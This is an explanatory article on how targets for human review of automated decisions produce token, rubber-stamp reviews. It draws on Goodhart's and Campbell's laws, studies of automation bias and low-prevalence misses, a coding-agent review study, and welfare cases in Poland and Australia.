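# How targets for human review of automated decisions lead to rubber-stamping

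## Human review of automated decisions and how it comes to be counted

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a computer system has decided about someone and changes it if necessary. Governments use such systems to assess benefit claims, lenders use them to grant or refuse credit, and online platforms use them to remove posts. Many laws require a person to take part. Organisations often show that they comply by reporting how many decisions people reviewed. Critics call it rubber-stamping when reviewers approve whatever the system produced.

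In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a benefit to help with her rent. Software compares the income she declared with her tax records, gives the claim a risk score of 82 out of 100 and proposes a refusal. A caseworker sees the proposal on a screen, with the score, a few lines of data and two buttons to confirm or change it. The caseworker confirms it, and the software records the caseworker's name and the time and sends the letter.

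The refusal is an automated decision, meaning an outcome for a person (or for a piece of content, such as a post) that software produces or largely determines. It counts as one even though a human pressed the button. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly recommends that an organisation treat a system as if it decided alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The report is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Laws differ on which decisions count as automated.

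The caseworker's step is the review. If the caseworker had changed the refusal to an approval, that would have been an override. The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers override. The review rate is the share of automated decisions that caseworkers review, so if the office makes 1,000 automated decisions in a month and caseworkers review 300, the review rate is 30%. A review target is a review rate, review count or number of reviewers that a rule, regulator or manager requires.

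The log entry is the same whether the caseworker opened the payslips, noticed that the tax record came from the wrong year and rang the claimant to ask, or just saw the 82 and clicked. A token review is a recorded review in which the reviewer did not, or could not, judge the case. Even a conscientious caseworker cannot judge this case without access to the tax record. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, makes much the same distinction between "ceremonial" sign-off and substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning.

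### Why rules require a person, and why regulators count

Lawmakers have several reasons for wanting a person involved. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) draws on work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who found that people in automated processes fill quite different roles. Some correct the system, some help to justify its decisions, and some are there to be accountable for them. In the corrective role, which is the obvious one, a caseworker who knows how seasonal work pays may see that an income looks odd only because the claimant picks fruit in summer.

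Dignity is a separate reason for human review. A person who loses her rent support has some claim to have another person consider her situation, whether or not the outcome changes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about the right to object to a decision, which it treats as a way to restore a person's status as well as a technical check. Another reason for review is that somebody has to answer for the decision, in court if necessary.

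A token review provides someone to hold responsible, but it catches no errors and gives the claimant no real hearing. According to Crick, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Yet *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every regulatory regime relies on.

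Counting reviews is easier than checking whether the safeguard works. An inspector can take a review rate from a database, however many decisions it covers, and a second inspector will get the same figure. To judge the reviews themselves, someone qualified has to reopen a sample of files, find out what the caseworker could see at the time, decide what the right outcome was and defend that view against the agency. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* lists what such a check would have to cover, including correction rates, the reasons for rejecting the system's output, time spent and staff training, and adds that case reviews are needed alongside the figures. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" to describe arrangements that only appear to provide control. According to that paper, a recorded review may be weak evidence that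 an organisation could have stopped a harmful course of events.

In January 2026, Utah let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports made up mainly of counts: how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the AI agreed. The company must also send excerpts from a random sample of cases and report complaints.

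The early approval figures from Utah's AI prescription refill pilot are hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months: the AI proposed a renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians who checked these proposals accepted 91% of them. Accurate software and attentive doctors would produce a figure like that, but so would doctors who approve most proposals by default. When the AI declined to renew, the physicians called it overly cautious in 31% of cases, which is some evidence that they weren't approving everything on the screen. Still, these were Doctronic's own physicians, and their disagreement favored more renewals. The state has begun an independent review.

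### Four forms of review target

AI laws rarely specify what percentage of decisions humans must review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the main European provision on human oversight of high-risk systems, sets no review rate. It covers what overseers must understand and be able to do, such as disregard or stop an output. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained how companies should comply with the oversight requirement or how anyone will enforce it.

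Utah's agreement is an exception, but it binds only one company. It requires a physician to review prescriptions for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. Even here the unit of counting is unclear, because Fortune (2026) reported the threshold as 250 renewals per medication category, which is a much larger number if there are many categories. Once the threshold is reached, doctors check 10% of cases, according to both Fortune and Fierce Healthcare.

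The clearest percentage requirement comes from outside AI, in a rule for laboratories that read cervical smears, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that a first reader judged negative. The laboratory has to pick cases at random from the whole caseload, include patients at higher risk, and finish the second reading before it reports the results. These conditions stop a laboratory from filling its 10% with the easiest slides or doing the second reading too late to matter, both of which a percentage alone would allow.

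A **headcount ratio** fixes how many reviewers an organisation must employ for a given volume of work, as Chinese norms do for moderators on short-video platforms. It is an even less direct measure of review quality than a review rate, because it counts the people available to review, regardless of what work they do.

**A quota per reviewer** is the number of cases each person must get through in an hour or a day. Managers usually set it, not legislators. The smear rule sets a maximum instead. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than an eight-hour day, which works out at nearly five minutes a slide. Under the rule, this limit "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", evidently because its drafters expected laboratories to treat the maximum as the normal workload.

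The daily limit also rose once machines began to pre-screen slides. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the US Food and Drug Administration set a limit of 200 slides a day when it approved the first such device in 2003. This cut the minimum average time per slide to under two and a half minutes. That may be reasonable if the machine points the reader to the right part of the slide, but the safe pace for a human reader now depends on how good the machine is.

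Some rules contain no number and only require a person to take part. In effect they set a target of 100%, since every decision without a person is a breach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation that wants to avoid the restriction needs to involve a person in each one. Utah's pilot began the same way. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that all requests still required a licensed practitioner's authorisation. Article 14 of the AI Act is looser, because it mainly concerns whether a person can step in and does not generally require one to look at each output.

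The yes-or-no form probably matters most in practice, because nobody has to pick a number. It is also the most demanding, because it requires a person to be involved in every decision. Compared with an agency that must review 10% of its decisions, an agency under this rule has to find ten times the hours or spend a tenth of the time on each decision.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, wrote in a 1970s paper on evaluating government programmes that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell presented these as two laws, which people now cite together as Campbell's law.

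One of Campbell's examples was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that the police solve. Where politicians pressed for a higher rate, some officers distorted the statistic by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. Others damaged the justice system as well, by arranging plea bargains in which burglars caught in the act got lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some they had not committed. In another example, staff at an employment office were rated by the number of cases they handled, and they conducted quick, ineffective interviews. A benefits reviewer with a daily quota is in much the same position. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal, so "law" is a strong word for his conclusion.

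Goodhart's law is closely related. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control things. Most people know the later wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that people now use the term so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably noticed the problem first. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that Goodhart and Campbell noticed it independently.

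Suppose a regulator compares twenty welfare offices and finds that those with high review rates make fewer mistakes, because careful managers both review more decisions and train their staff better. The regulator then requires a review rate of 90% everywhere. Soon all twenty offices report 90%, and nobody can tell from the figure which of them are careful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the relationship between review rates and mistakes no longer holds once the rate is a target. Now suppose that caseworkers in one of the careful offices used to read three files in ten closely, and have started to skim nine in ten. Campbell's law also covers this decline in the reviews themselves. The decline is more serious than the loss of a useful statistic, which the regulator can replace, because claimants cannot easily undo a wrongful refusal.

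Goodhart later pointed out that authorities who set a target also have a reason to show that it has been met, and so may be lenient with those who manipulate the outcome.

### How a review rate rises without better review

A review rate is the number of human reviews divided by the number of automated decisions. It can rise for the right reason, when an office hires more reviewers and gives them the same time per case as before. It can also rise in three other ways.

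Reviews can become less thorough, as the same staff pass more cases in the same hours. Counts can become inflated when the office records other things as reviews, such as every time somebody opened a file, or one click that approved a batch of fifty. The office can also call fewer things decisions. It might relabel some outcomes as "recommendations" or "routine updates", which removes them from the denominator of the review rate. The police officers who left complaints unrecorded raised the clearance rate in the same way.

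A hypothetical benefits office makes 1,000 automated decisions a month. Its caseworkers have 150 hours for review, enough for 300 cases at 30 minutes each. Head office then asks them to review 90% of the decisions, or 900 cases.

| What the office does | Decisions counted | Reviews recorded | Genuine time per reviewed case | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 1,000 | 300 | 30 minutes | 30% |
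| Triples its review hours to 450 | 1,000 | 900 | 30 minutes | 90% |
| Empties the reviews | 1,000 | 900 | 10 minutes | 90% |
| Inflates the count | 1,000 | 900, of which 300 real | 30 minutes for the real ones | 90% |
| Calls 667 outcomes something else | 333 | 300 | 30 minutes | 90% |

Head office sees only the last column. The first response takes 300 extra hours a month and the others take almost no extra time, so the others are tempting. An office can also use a little of each, and then no single step looks like cheating.

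An auditor can detect more cursory reviews from the time stamps, if the system keeps them, and inflated counts by matching the log to the files. Relabelled decisions are harder to detect because they no longer appear in the data the auditor receives. To find them, somebody has to ask what the software does that the office does not report.

### Three causes of token review

A token review can result from an incentive to meet a target, from lack of time or from deference to the machine. The last two can occur without a target, so a token review does not prove that anyone was gaming one.

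Campbell had incentives in mind as the cause. Reviewers or their managers gain when a number rises or suffer when it falls, and an empty review raises it as much as a full one. Removing the target would therefore remove the reason for the empty reviews.

Lack of time can lead to rubber-stamping even when nobody counts reviews. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, describes a setting in which reviewers or their organisations carry the blame for errors, review capacity is limited and grows slowly, and an open population of submitters can produce more with little effort. Once the volume stays above capacity, review becomes nominal. The paper points to academic publishing, where researchers who took up large language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on field and background. This shows that the load is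 rising, but not that reviewers are failing under it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how they might fail, with repeated approval requests wearing them down until they approve by reflex. It adds that this can go on unnoticed long before anything visibly breaks.

Reviewers can defer to a machine even when they have plenty of time and no quota. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists, and no review target explains the drop. LAAF raises a more recent concern, that reviewers start simply approving output when it reads fluently enough.

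The causes reinforce one another, so it is hard to tell them apart in real cases. A target of 90% with no new staff leaves less time for each case, and the EDPS notes, citing work on aviation, that time pressure can make automation bias worse. The target is then the initial cause, although the reviewer may feel only tired or may sincerely trust the score. The best evidence would compare reviews before and after an organisation introduced a target, with workload and software unchanged.

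Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and unclear guidance on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. This gave advisers an incentive to accept the algorithm's result, but not to review more cases. The EDPS does not mention a review target, so the Polish case is good evidence that human oversight can be ineffective, but not that counting reviews makes it so.

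The EDPS reports that many employees working on Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, processed debt notices without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that favoured volume over accuracy. Management wanted to increase the number of debt notices, not the number of reviews, and reviewing the notices slowed their output.

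## Why more reviews can mean fewer errors caught

With the same staff, a higher review rate leaves less time for each case, but reviewers also see more of the wrong decisions. The number of errors they catch could go up or down, depending largely on how long a reviewer needs to find a mistake.

### Errors caught in a fixed number of hours

Suppose an agency makes N automated decisions and its reviewers check a randomly chosen share r of them in H hours. The time per case is

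t = H / (rN)

The error prevalence, e, is the share of automated decisions that are wrong before any review, so the reviewers see rNe wrong decisions. The catch rate, p(t), is the share of those that they spot and correct when they have time t for each case. This gives

errors caught = r × N × e × p(t)

A higher review rate puts more wrong decisions in front of a reviewer, but it also leaves less time for each review, which lowers the chance of spotting each error.

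In this invented example, an agency has 10,000 decisions, of which 300 (3%) are wrong, and 500 hours for review. Reviewers spend the first four minutes of each case reading the file and find no errors while they do. After that, the share of errors they catch, p, rises quickly with the minutes spent per case, t, and then levels off, following p = 1 − exp(−(t − 4)/6). The last column of the table shows the results if reviewers could start finding errors at once, so that p = 1 − exp(−t/6).

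| Review rate | Minutes per case | Wrong decisions seen | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors caught with no reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 30 | 99% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 10 | 90 | 63% | 57 | 73 |
| 50% | 6 | 150 | 28% | 43 | 95 |
| 100% | 3 | 300 | 0% | 0 | 118 |

When reading time is included, the agency catches the most errors at a review rate of about 31%, which leaves just under ten minutes a case. Above that rate, reviewers catch fewer errors as the rate rises, and from 75% upwards they catch none. Reading all 10,000 files would alone take 667 hours, but the agency has only 500 hours for review.

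Without the reading time, more reviews are always better in this example. Because rN equals H/t, the formula can be written as H × e × p(t)/t, so what matters is the catch rate per minute spent. If the first minute on a file is the most productive, it makes sense to spend one minute on as many files as possible. If the first four minutes catch no errors, every additional file wastes four minutes. In general, raising the review rate helps as long as p(t) is greater than t × p′(t), where p′(t) is how fast the catch rate is rising at t minutes.

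Whether more reviews catch fewer errors depends on the shape of p(t), which an agency would have to measure for each type of case. The reading time is probably long for a benefit claim with several documents and short for a post that plainly breaks a platform's rules. Better tools could shorten it, but an explanation of the decision saves no time if it takes as long to check as the original file. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance on a system only under certain conditions, notably when engaging with the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided.

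The calculation also assumes that every case gets equal time. Under a 100% target, the reviewers could click through 7,000 cases at ten seconds each and spend the remaining 480 hours on the other 3,000. They would catch about 55 errors, almost as many as at a 30% review rate and far more than if they conscientiously spent three minutes on every case. But 7,000 of the entries in the log would be token reviews.

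### Reviewing the riskiest cases first

Suppose the same agency can rank its decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, so it doesn't have to choose cases at random. The riskiest tenth of decisions contains 50% of the 300 errors, the riskiest fifth 70%, the riskiest three-tenths 80%, and the riskiest half 95%.

| Review rate, riskiest cases first | Wrong decisions seen | Errors caught | Errors caught with no reading time |
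|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 148 | 149 |
| 20% | 210 | 176 | 193 |
| 30% | 240 | 152 | 195 |
| 50% | 285 | 81 | 180 |
| 100% | 300 | 0 | 118 |

The agency now catches about three times as many errors at its best review rate, which has fallen to around 20%. As the last column shows, even if reviewers could find errors from the first second, going from 30% to 100% would cut the number caught from 195 to 118, because the additional cases contain few errors and take time from cases that contain many. The argument against a high review rate is therefore stronger, and needs fewer assumptions, when the agency can tell which cases are risky.

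That condition is hard to meet, because a ranking from the same software may miss the same errors. If the software used the wrong year's tax record for forty claimants and did not flag them, their cases will be at the bottom of the list and nobody will review them. Reviewing a random sample alongside the risky cases guards against this, and the American rule on cervical smears requires both.

Systems that look equally good can also need different amounts of review. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test of AI agents for businesses in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A regulator who set a single review rate for both would require too much review of one or too little of the other.

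Software developers face the same choice when an AI agent asks for permission to act. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions go ahead automatically and requiring approval for risky ones. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that developers look at each request less closely as they receive more requests in a session. If that is right, every unnecessary request makes developers less likely to catch errors in the necessary ones.

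### What happens when only the count earns a reward

So far the reviewers have been trying to catch as many errors as they can. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a multitask model that explains why reviewers might stop trying. In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

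A reviewer has to complete reviews, which the software counts, and take care over them, which nobody sees. On a flat salary, many reviewers will take some care anyway, out of professional pride or because it makes the work more interesting. Once the employer pays a bonus for each completed review (or threatens those who complete too few), any time spent on care is time the reviewer could have used to finish more reviews. Reviewers then put less effort into care and more into finishing reviews, even if they are no lazier than before.

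Holmström and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward for the counted task should be. In a simplified form, when the other task is impossible to measure, the best reward is proportional to

B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the counted task, and B₂ is the same for the uncounted task. k is how much uncounted effort the worker drops for each unit of effort added to the counted task. In the full expression, the reward is also smaller when the count is a noisy measure and the worker dislikes risk. A review completed without care is almost useless as a check on errors, so B₁ is small. If reviewers also give up some care for each extra review, the calculated reward is zero or negative, and the employer would do better to pay a flat salary.

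The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If reviewers get better with practice, doing more reviews may make them more careful or skilled. In that case k becomes negative, and rewarding the count does some good. This might well hold for a new reviewer with plenty of time, but it seems much less likely for an experienced one who is already behind. Quotas for American disability judges are a closer real-world case than anything in the model.

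Spatola, a social psychologist, makes a related argument about government offices. When time is short and managers press for output, it becomes reasonable for an individual to accept what the machine proposes, because questioning it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Spatola's experiments suggest the habit can last. People who had used a system that gave them direct answers came to rely on it, and then became worse at noticing even its obvious errors.

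### Rare errors are easier to miss

The catch rate also tends to fall when errors are rare, as they are in a reasonably good automated system. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in experiments where people search pictures for a target. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

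Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe compared how specialists read the same mammograms in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a test where it was common. HealthManagement.org's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test. People miss the rarest kinds of target most often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game that imitates airport baggage screening found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

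In the errors-caught formula, p therefore depends on e as well as on t. Suppose better software cuts the error prevalence from 3% to 1%. Reviewers now see a third as many errors and probably miss a larger share of them, so the number they catch falls by more than two-thirds. Claimants are still better off because the software makes fewer errors, but the review adds less than it did while the office pays for the same hours.

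Giving reviewers more time may not solve the problem. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation that people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, and also give up sooner. A schedule that allows ten minutes doesn't help someone who gives up after two. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time.

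Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed. Experimenters made people wait before answering, filmed them while they searched, and used eye trackers to show them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. The low-prevalence effect persisted despite all of these. A rule that sets a minimum number of minutes per case resembles the enforced wait. In their own experiments, Becker and colleagues reduced the effect by mixing in pictures with known targets, much as an office might use seeded errors (cases with a known mistake, added to the queue to see whether reviewers notice).

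The effect may not fully carry over to an office. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which it appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. The feedback seems to teach them how rare the targets are. People without feedback didn't show the effect when matching faces or spotting road hazards, and in some sorting tasks they erred in the opposite direction, counting too many things as targets. Most caseworkers rarely find out whether a decision they approved was correct, so they may be less affected than the people in Wolfe's laboratory. But mammographers don't get immediate feedback in the clinic either, and they missed more there. Caseworkers who know that their software is usually right probably become less watchful, but the 30% figure from a picture search can't be applied to benefit claims.

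### What a wrong suggestion does to the reviewer

Unlike a person doing a visual search, a reviewer starts from the machine's answer, which can make matters worse. In the experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which the EDPS cites, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told radiologists that an AI system would suggest a score on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

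When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct score about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct score 19.8% of the time, those with moderate experience 24.8%, and the most experienced 45.5%.

The study used a simulated AI system, so its result doesn't go out of date as the technology improves. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a simulation with 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 can't directly show what happens with a real system. Users would probably stop trusting a commercial tool that was wrong that often, and they might watch it less closely if it was wrong less often.

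AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which ten readers went through cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool marking suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases. In the 14 where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less intensively. The researchers call it a pilot study, and 14 cases are few, but these cancers can't simply have been hard to see, because the same readers found more of them without AI.

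When the AI wrongly marked something in a healthy breast, the readers were right more often than without AI (39% of the time instead of 21%). They could look at a mark and dismiss it, but they did worse when a mark was missing. This matters for offices that send people only the cases the software has flagged, because a missing flag may be more misleading than a wrong one.

False alarms can sway less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the number of readings in which inexperienced doctors found nothing unusual fell from 19 out of 30 to 7. For very experienced doctors, the number stayed at 19.

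### Reviewers who make things worse

Reviewers can also make wrong overrides, changing decisions that were right. The errors-caught formula does not include these, and they can easily cancel out the benefit of review. At a 30% review rate, the invented agency's reviewers see 90 wrong decisions and 2,910 correct ones. They fix 57 of the wrong ones. If they wrongly change just 2% of the correct ones, they create 58 new errors, and the agency ends up with slightly more errors than it would have with no review.

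Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found something similar in a 2021 experiment, which they summarise in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to use short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and the two kinds of estimate were almost identical. Some students had to accept the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

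The adjustments made the final predictions less accurate overall, although the loss for the model's estimates was small enough that it could be due to chance. More worryingly, the students were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust one with a large error, they changed it by less. An overseer is supposed to step in when the machine is badly wrong.

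The students had only a short profile and no way to investigate further. A caseworker who sees only a score and a few lines of data is in much the same position, though one who can phone the claimant is better placed. The option to adjust did make students more willing to use the algorithm, by 7 percentage points, and more confident in their predictions. Human review can thus increase trust in a system without improving its decisions.

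### Checking the work of a coding agent

The clearest step-by-step account of how a review goes wrong comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. For each person, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and code with a silent defect in two. A silent defect passed the tests but broke a written requirement. In one task, for example, the program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the tests didn't guarantee the code was right.

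The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They had no quota or time limit, and two-thirds of the tasks contained some kind of defect, so neither pressure to hurry nor the rarity of defects can explain the misses.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory tests. But in 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested something related to the task's requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35, the person had the evidence on the screen and didn't recognise it. An activity log would have recorded nearly all of these cases as reviews, with some justification.

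People were also usually confident when they failed to fix the defect. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are confident in their decisions would therefore reveal little about their errors.

Time appears to fit the errors-caught formula. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it. The figures don't show that people who missed a defect would have found it with five more minutes, and many of them had stopped because they believed they had finished. Longer stretches without typing distinguished the successful checks, and participants may have spent that time reading and thinking.

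More encouragingly, participants fixed 28% of silent defects at first and 51% after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. A recent visible failure may also have helped. People fixed half of the silent defects that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it only hints that a single success is enough to make someone less vigilant.

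### A company that doubled its output

If overloaded reviewers miss more errors, more errors should get through when a company doubles its reviewers' workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines such a company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year with the help of AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into its software. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

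Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at around half.

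This is roughly what the multitask model predicts. The company counted merged changes and got more of them, while careful review, which it didn't count, declined. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The flat revert share is evidence against a simple version of the overload argument. The number of changes that went through without a human comment roughly quadrupled, based on the figures above. If human comments had been stopping many serious mistakes, the revert share should have risen.

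The two can be reconciled in several ways. Automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%, and may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. AI may have written code with fewer errors, in which case a lower catch rate would do less damage. Or the human reviewers may never have caught many of the errors that lead to a revert. Reverts are also a crude measure, since somebody has to notice a problem before undoing the change. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

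The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. This looks more like reading some cases properly and clicking through the rest than giving every case half the time. In the invented agency, reading selectively caught 55 errors, while halving the time on every case caught none. Approval without comment isn't necessarily a token review, since a competent reader may have nothing to add, but if reviewers did read selectively, that would help explain why quality held up.

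The company had set a target for output, not for review, so this isn't a direct test of a review target's effects. It could let its review rate fall, and late in the period it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues advise other companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and to decide in advance which changes don't need human review. A company that had to show a human review of every change couldn't have exempted any, so it would have had to hire more reviewers or ask the existing ones for even more approvals.

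## Token reviews in welfare and insurance

Polish caseworkers could change the results of an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups, but they almost never did. Their review became a formality even though no review target is known to have applied. At Cigna, an American health insurer, doctors rejected claims in bulk even though many states required a doctor to review them first.

### How Poland scored its unemployed

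The sorting began with an interview. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a questionnaire of 24 questions, with each answer worth between 0 and 8 points. The software rated people with more points as harder to employ. It filled in eight of the answers from registration data such as age and education, and the caseworker ticked the other 16.

The points reflected officials' idea of a good jobseeker. People who had registered mainly to get help finding work received 0 points, those who wanted health insurance received 4, and those who wanted a pre-retirement benefit received 8. Anyone who thought the office should find them a job received 7. Women got one point automatically. People who scored above 22 were put in the second group, or "profile", and those who scored above 59 were put in the third.

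People in the second profile could get the widest range of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. People in the third could use none of the regular programmes, and offices rarely ran the special ones the law reserved for them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

The third profile did have one advantage, since it let people keep their free health insurance without having to look for work. Flaszyńska (2020) writes in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that the questionnaire began to circulate online and that some people chose their answers to end up in the third profile. Caseworkers therefore had to look out for these people as well as those whom the software had wrongly cut off from help.

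It was also hard to say what a correct profile would be. The law called for help that suited the person's needs. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) uses internal ministry documents to show that officials instead adjusted the formula until it put roughly the shares of unemployed people they wanted in each profile, with 20% in the first, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. They later changed the shares to 15%, 70% and 15%, which affected hundreds of thousands of people by the ministry's own estimate. Nobody had done a statistical analysis linking the scores to people's needs or their chances of finding work.

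A reviewer needs some idea of the right answer to catch an error. A caseworker looking at a score of 61 had little to compare it with except a personal impression of the jobseeker.

### Five minutes for an interview

The ministry advised caseworkers to hide the questionnaire and its list of answers from the person they were interviewing, to make cheating harder. In one question, caseworkers asked what the person was ready to do to improve their chances of employment. The question sounded open, but the caseworker had a fixed list of answers on the screen, including moving house, working part-time and taking a job without a contract. Someone willing to work part-time might not think to mention it.

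Jobseekers couldn't see which answers the caseworker had ticked, so they couldn't correct them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, quote one who didn't know there were three profiles and said the caseworker had just started asking questions. Jobseekers who refused to take part lost their registered unemployed status for 120 days after a first refusal, according to the explanatory memorandum (*Uzasadnienie*) from the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament, for the bill that later abolished profiling.

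In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each caseworker, and the reform added the interviews without easing the staff shortage. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry statistics showing that the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. At that speed, they suspect, caseworkers skipped some of the questions. Many interviews also took place in shared offices, where people may have been reluctant to talk about their health or family.

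Most of those minutes must have gone on filling in the form, leaving little time to ask whether the result made sense. Flaszyńska writes that profiling became a routine procedure over time.

### The paperwork for disagreeing

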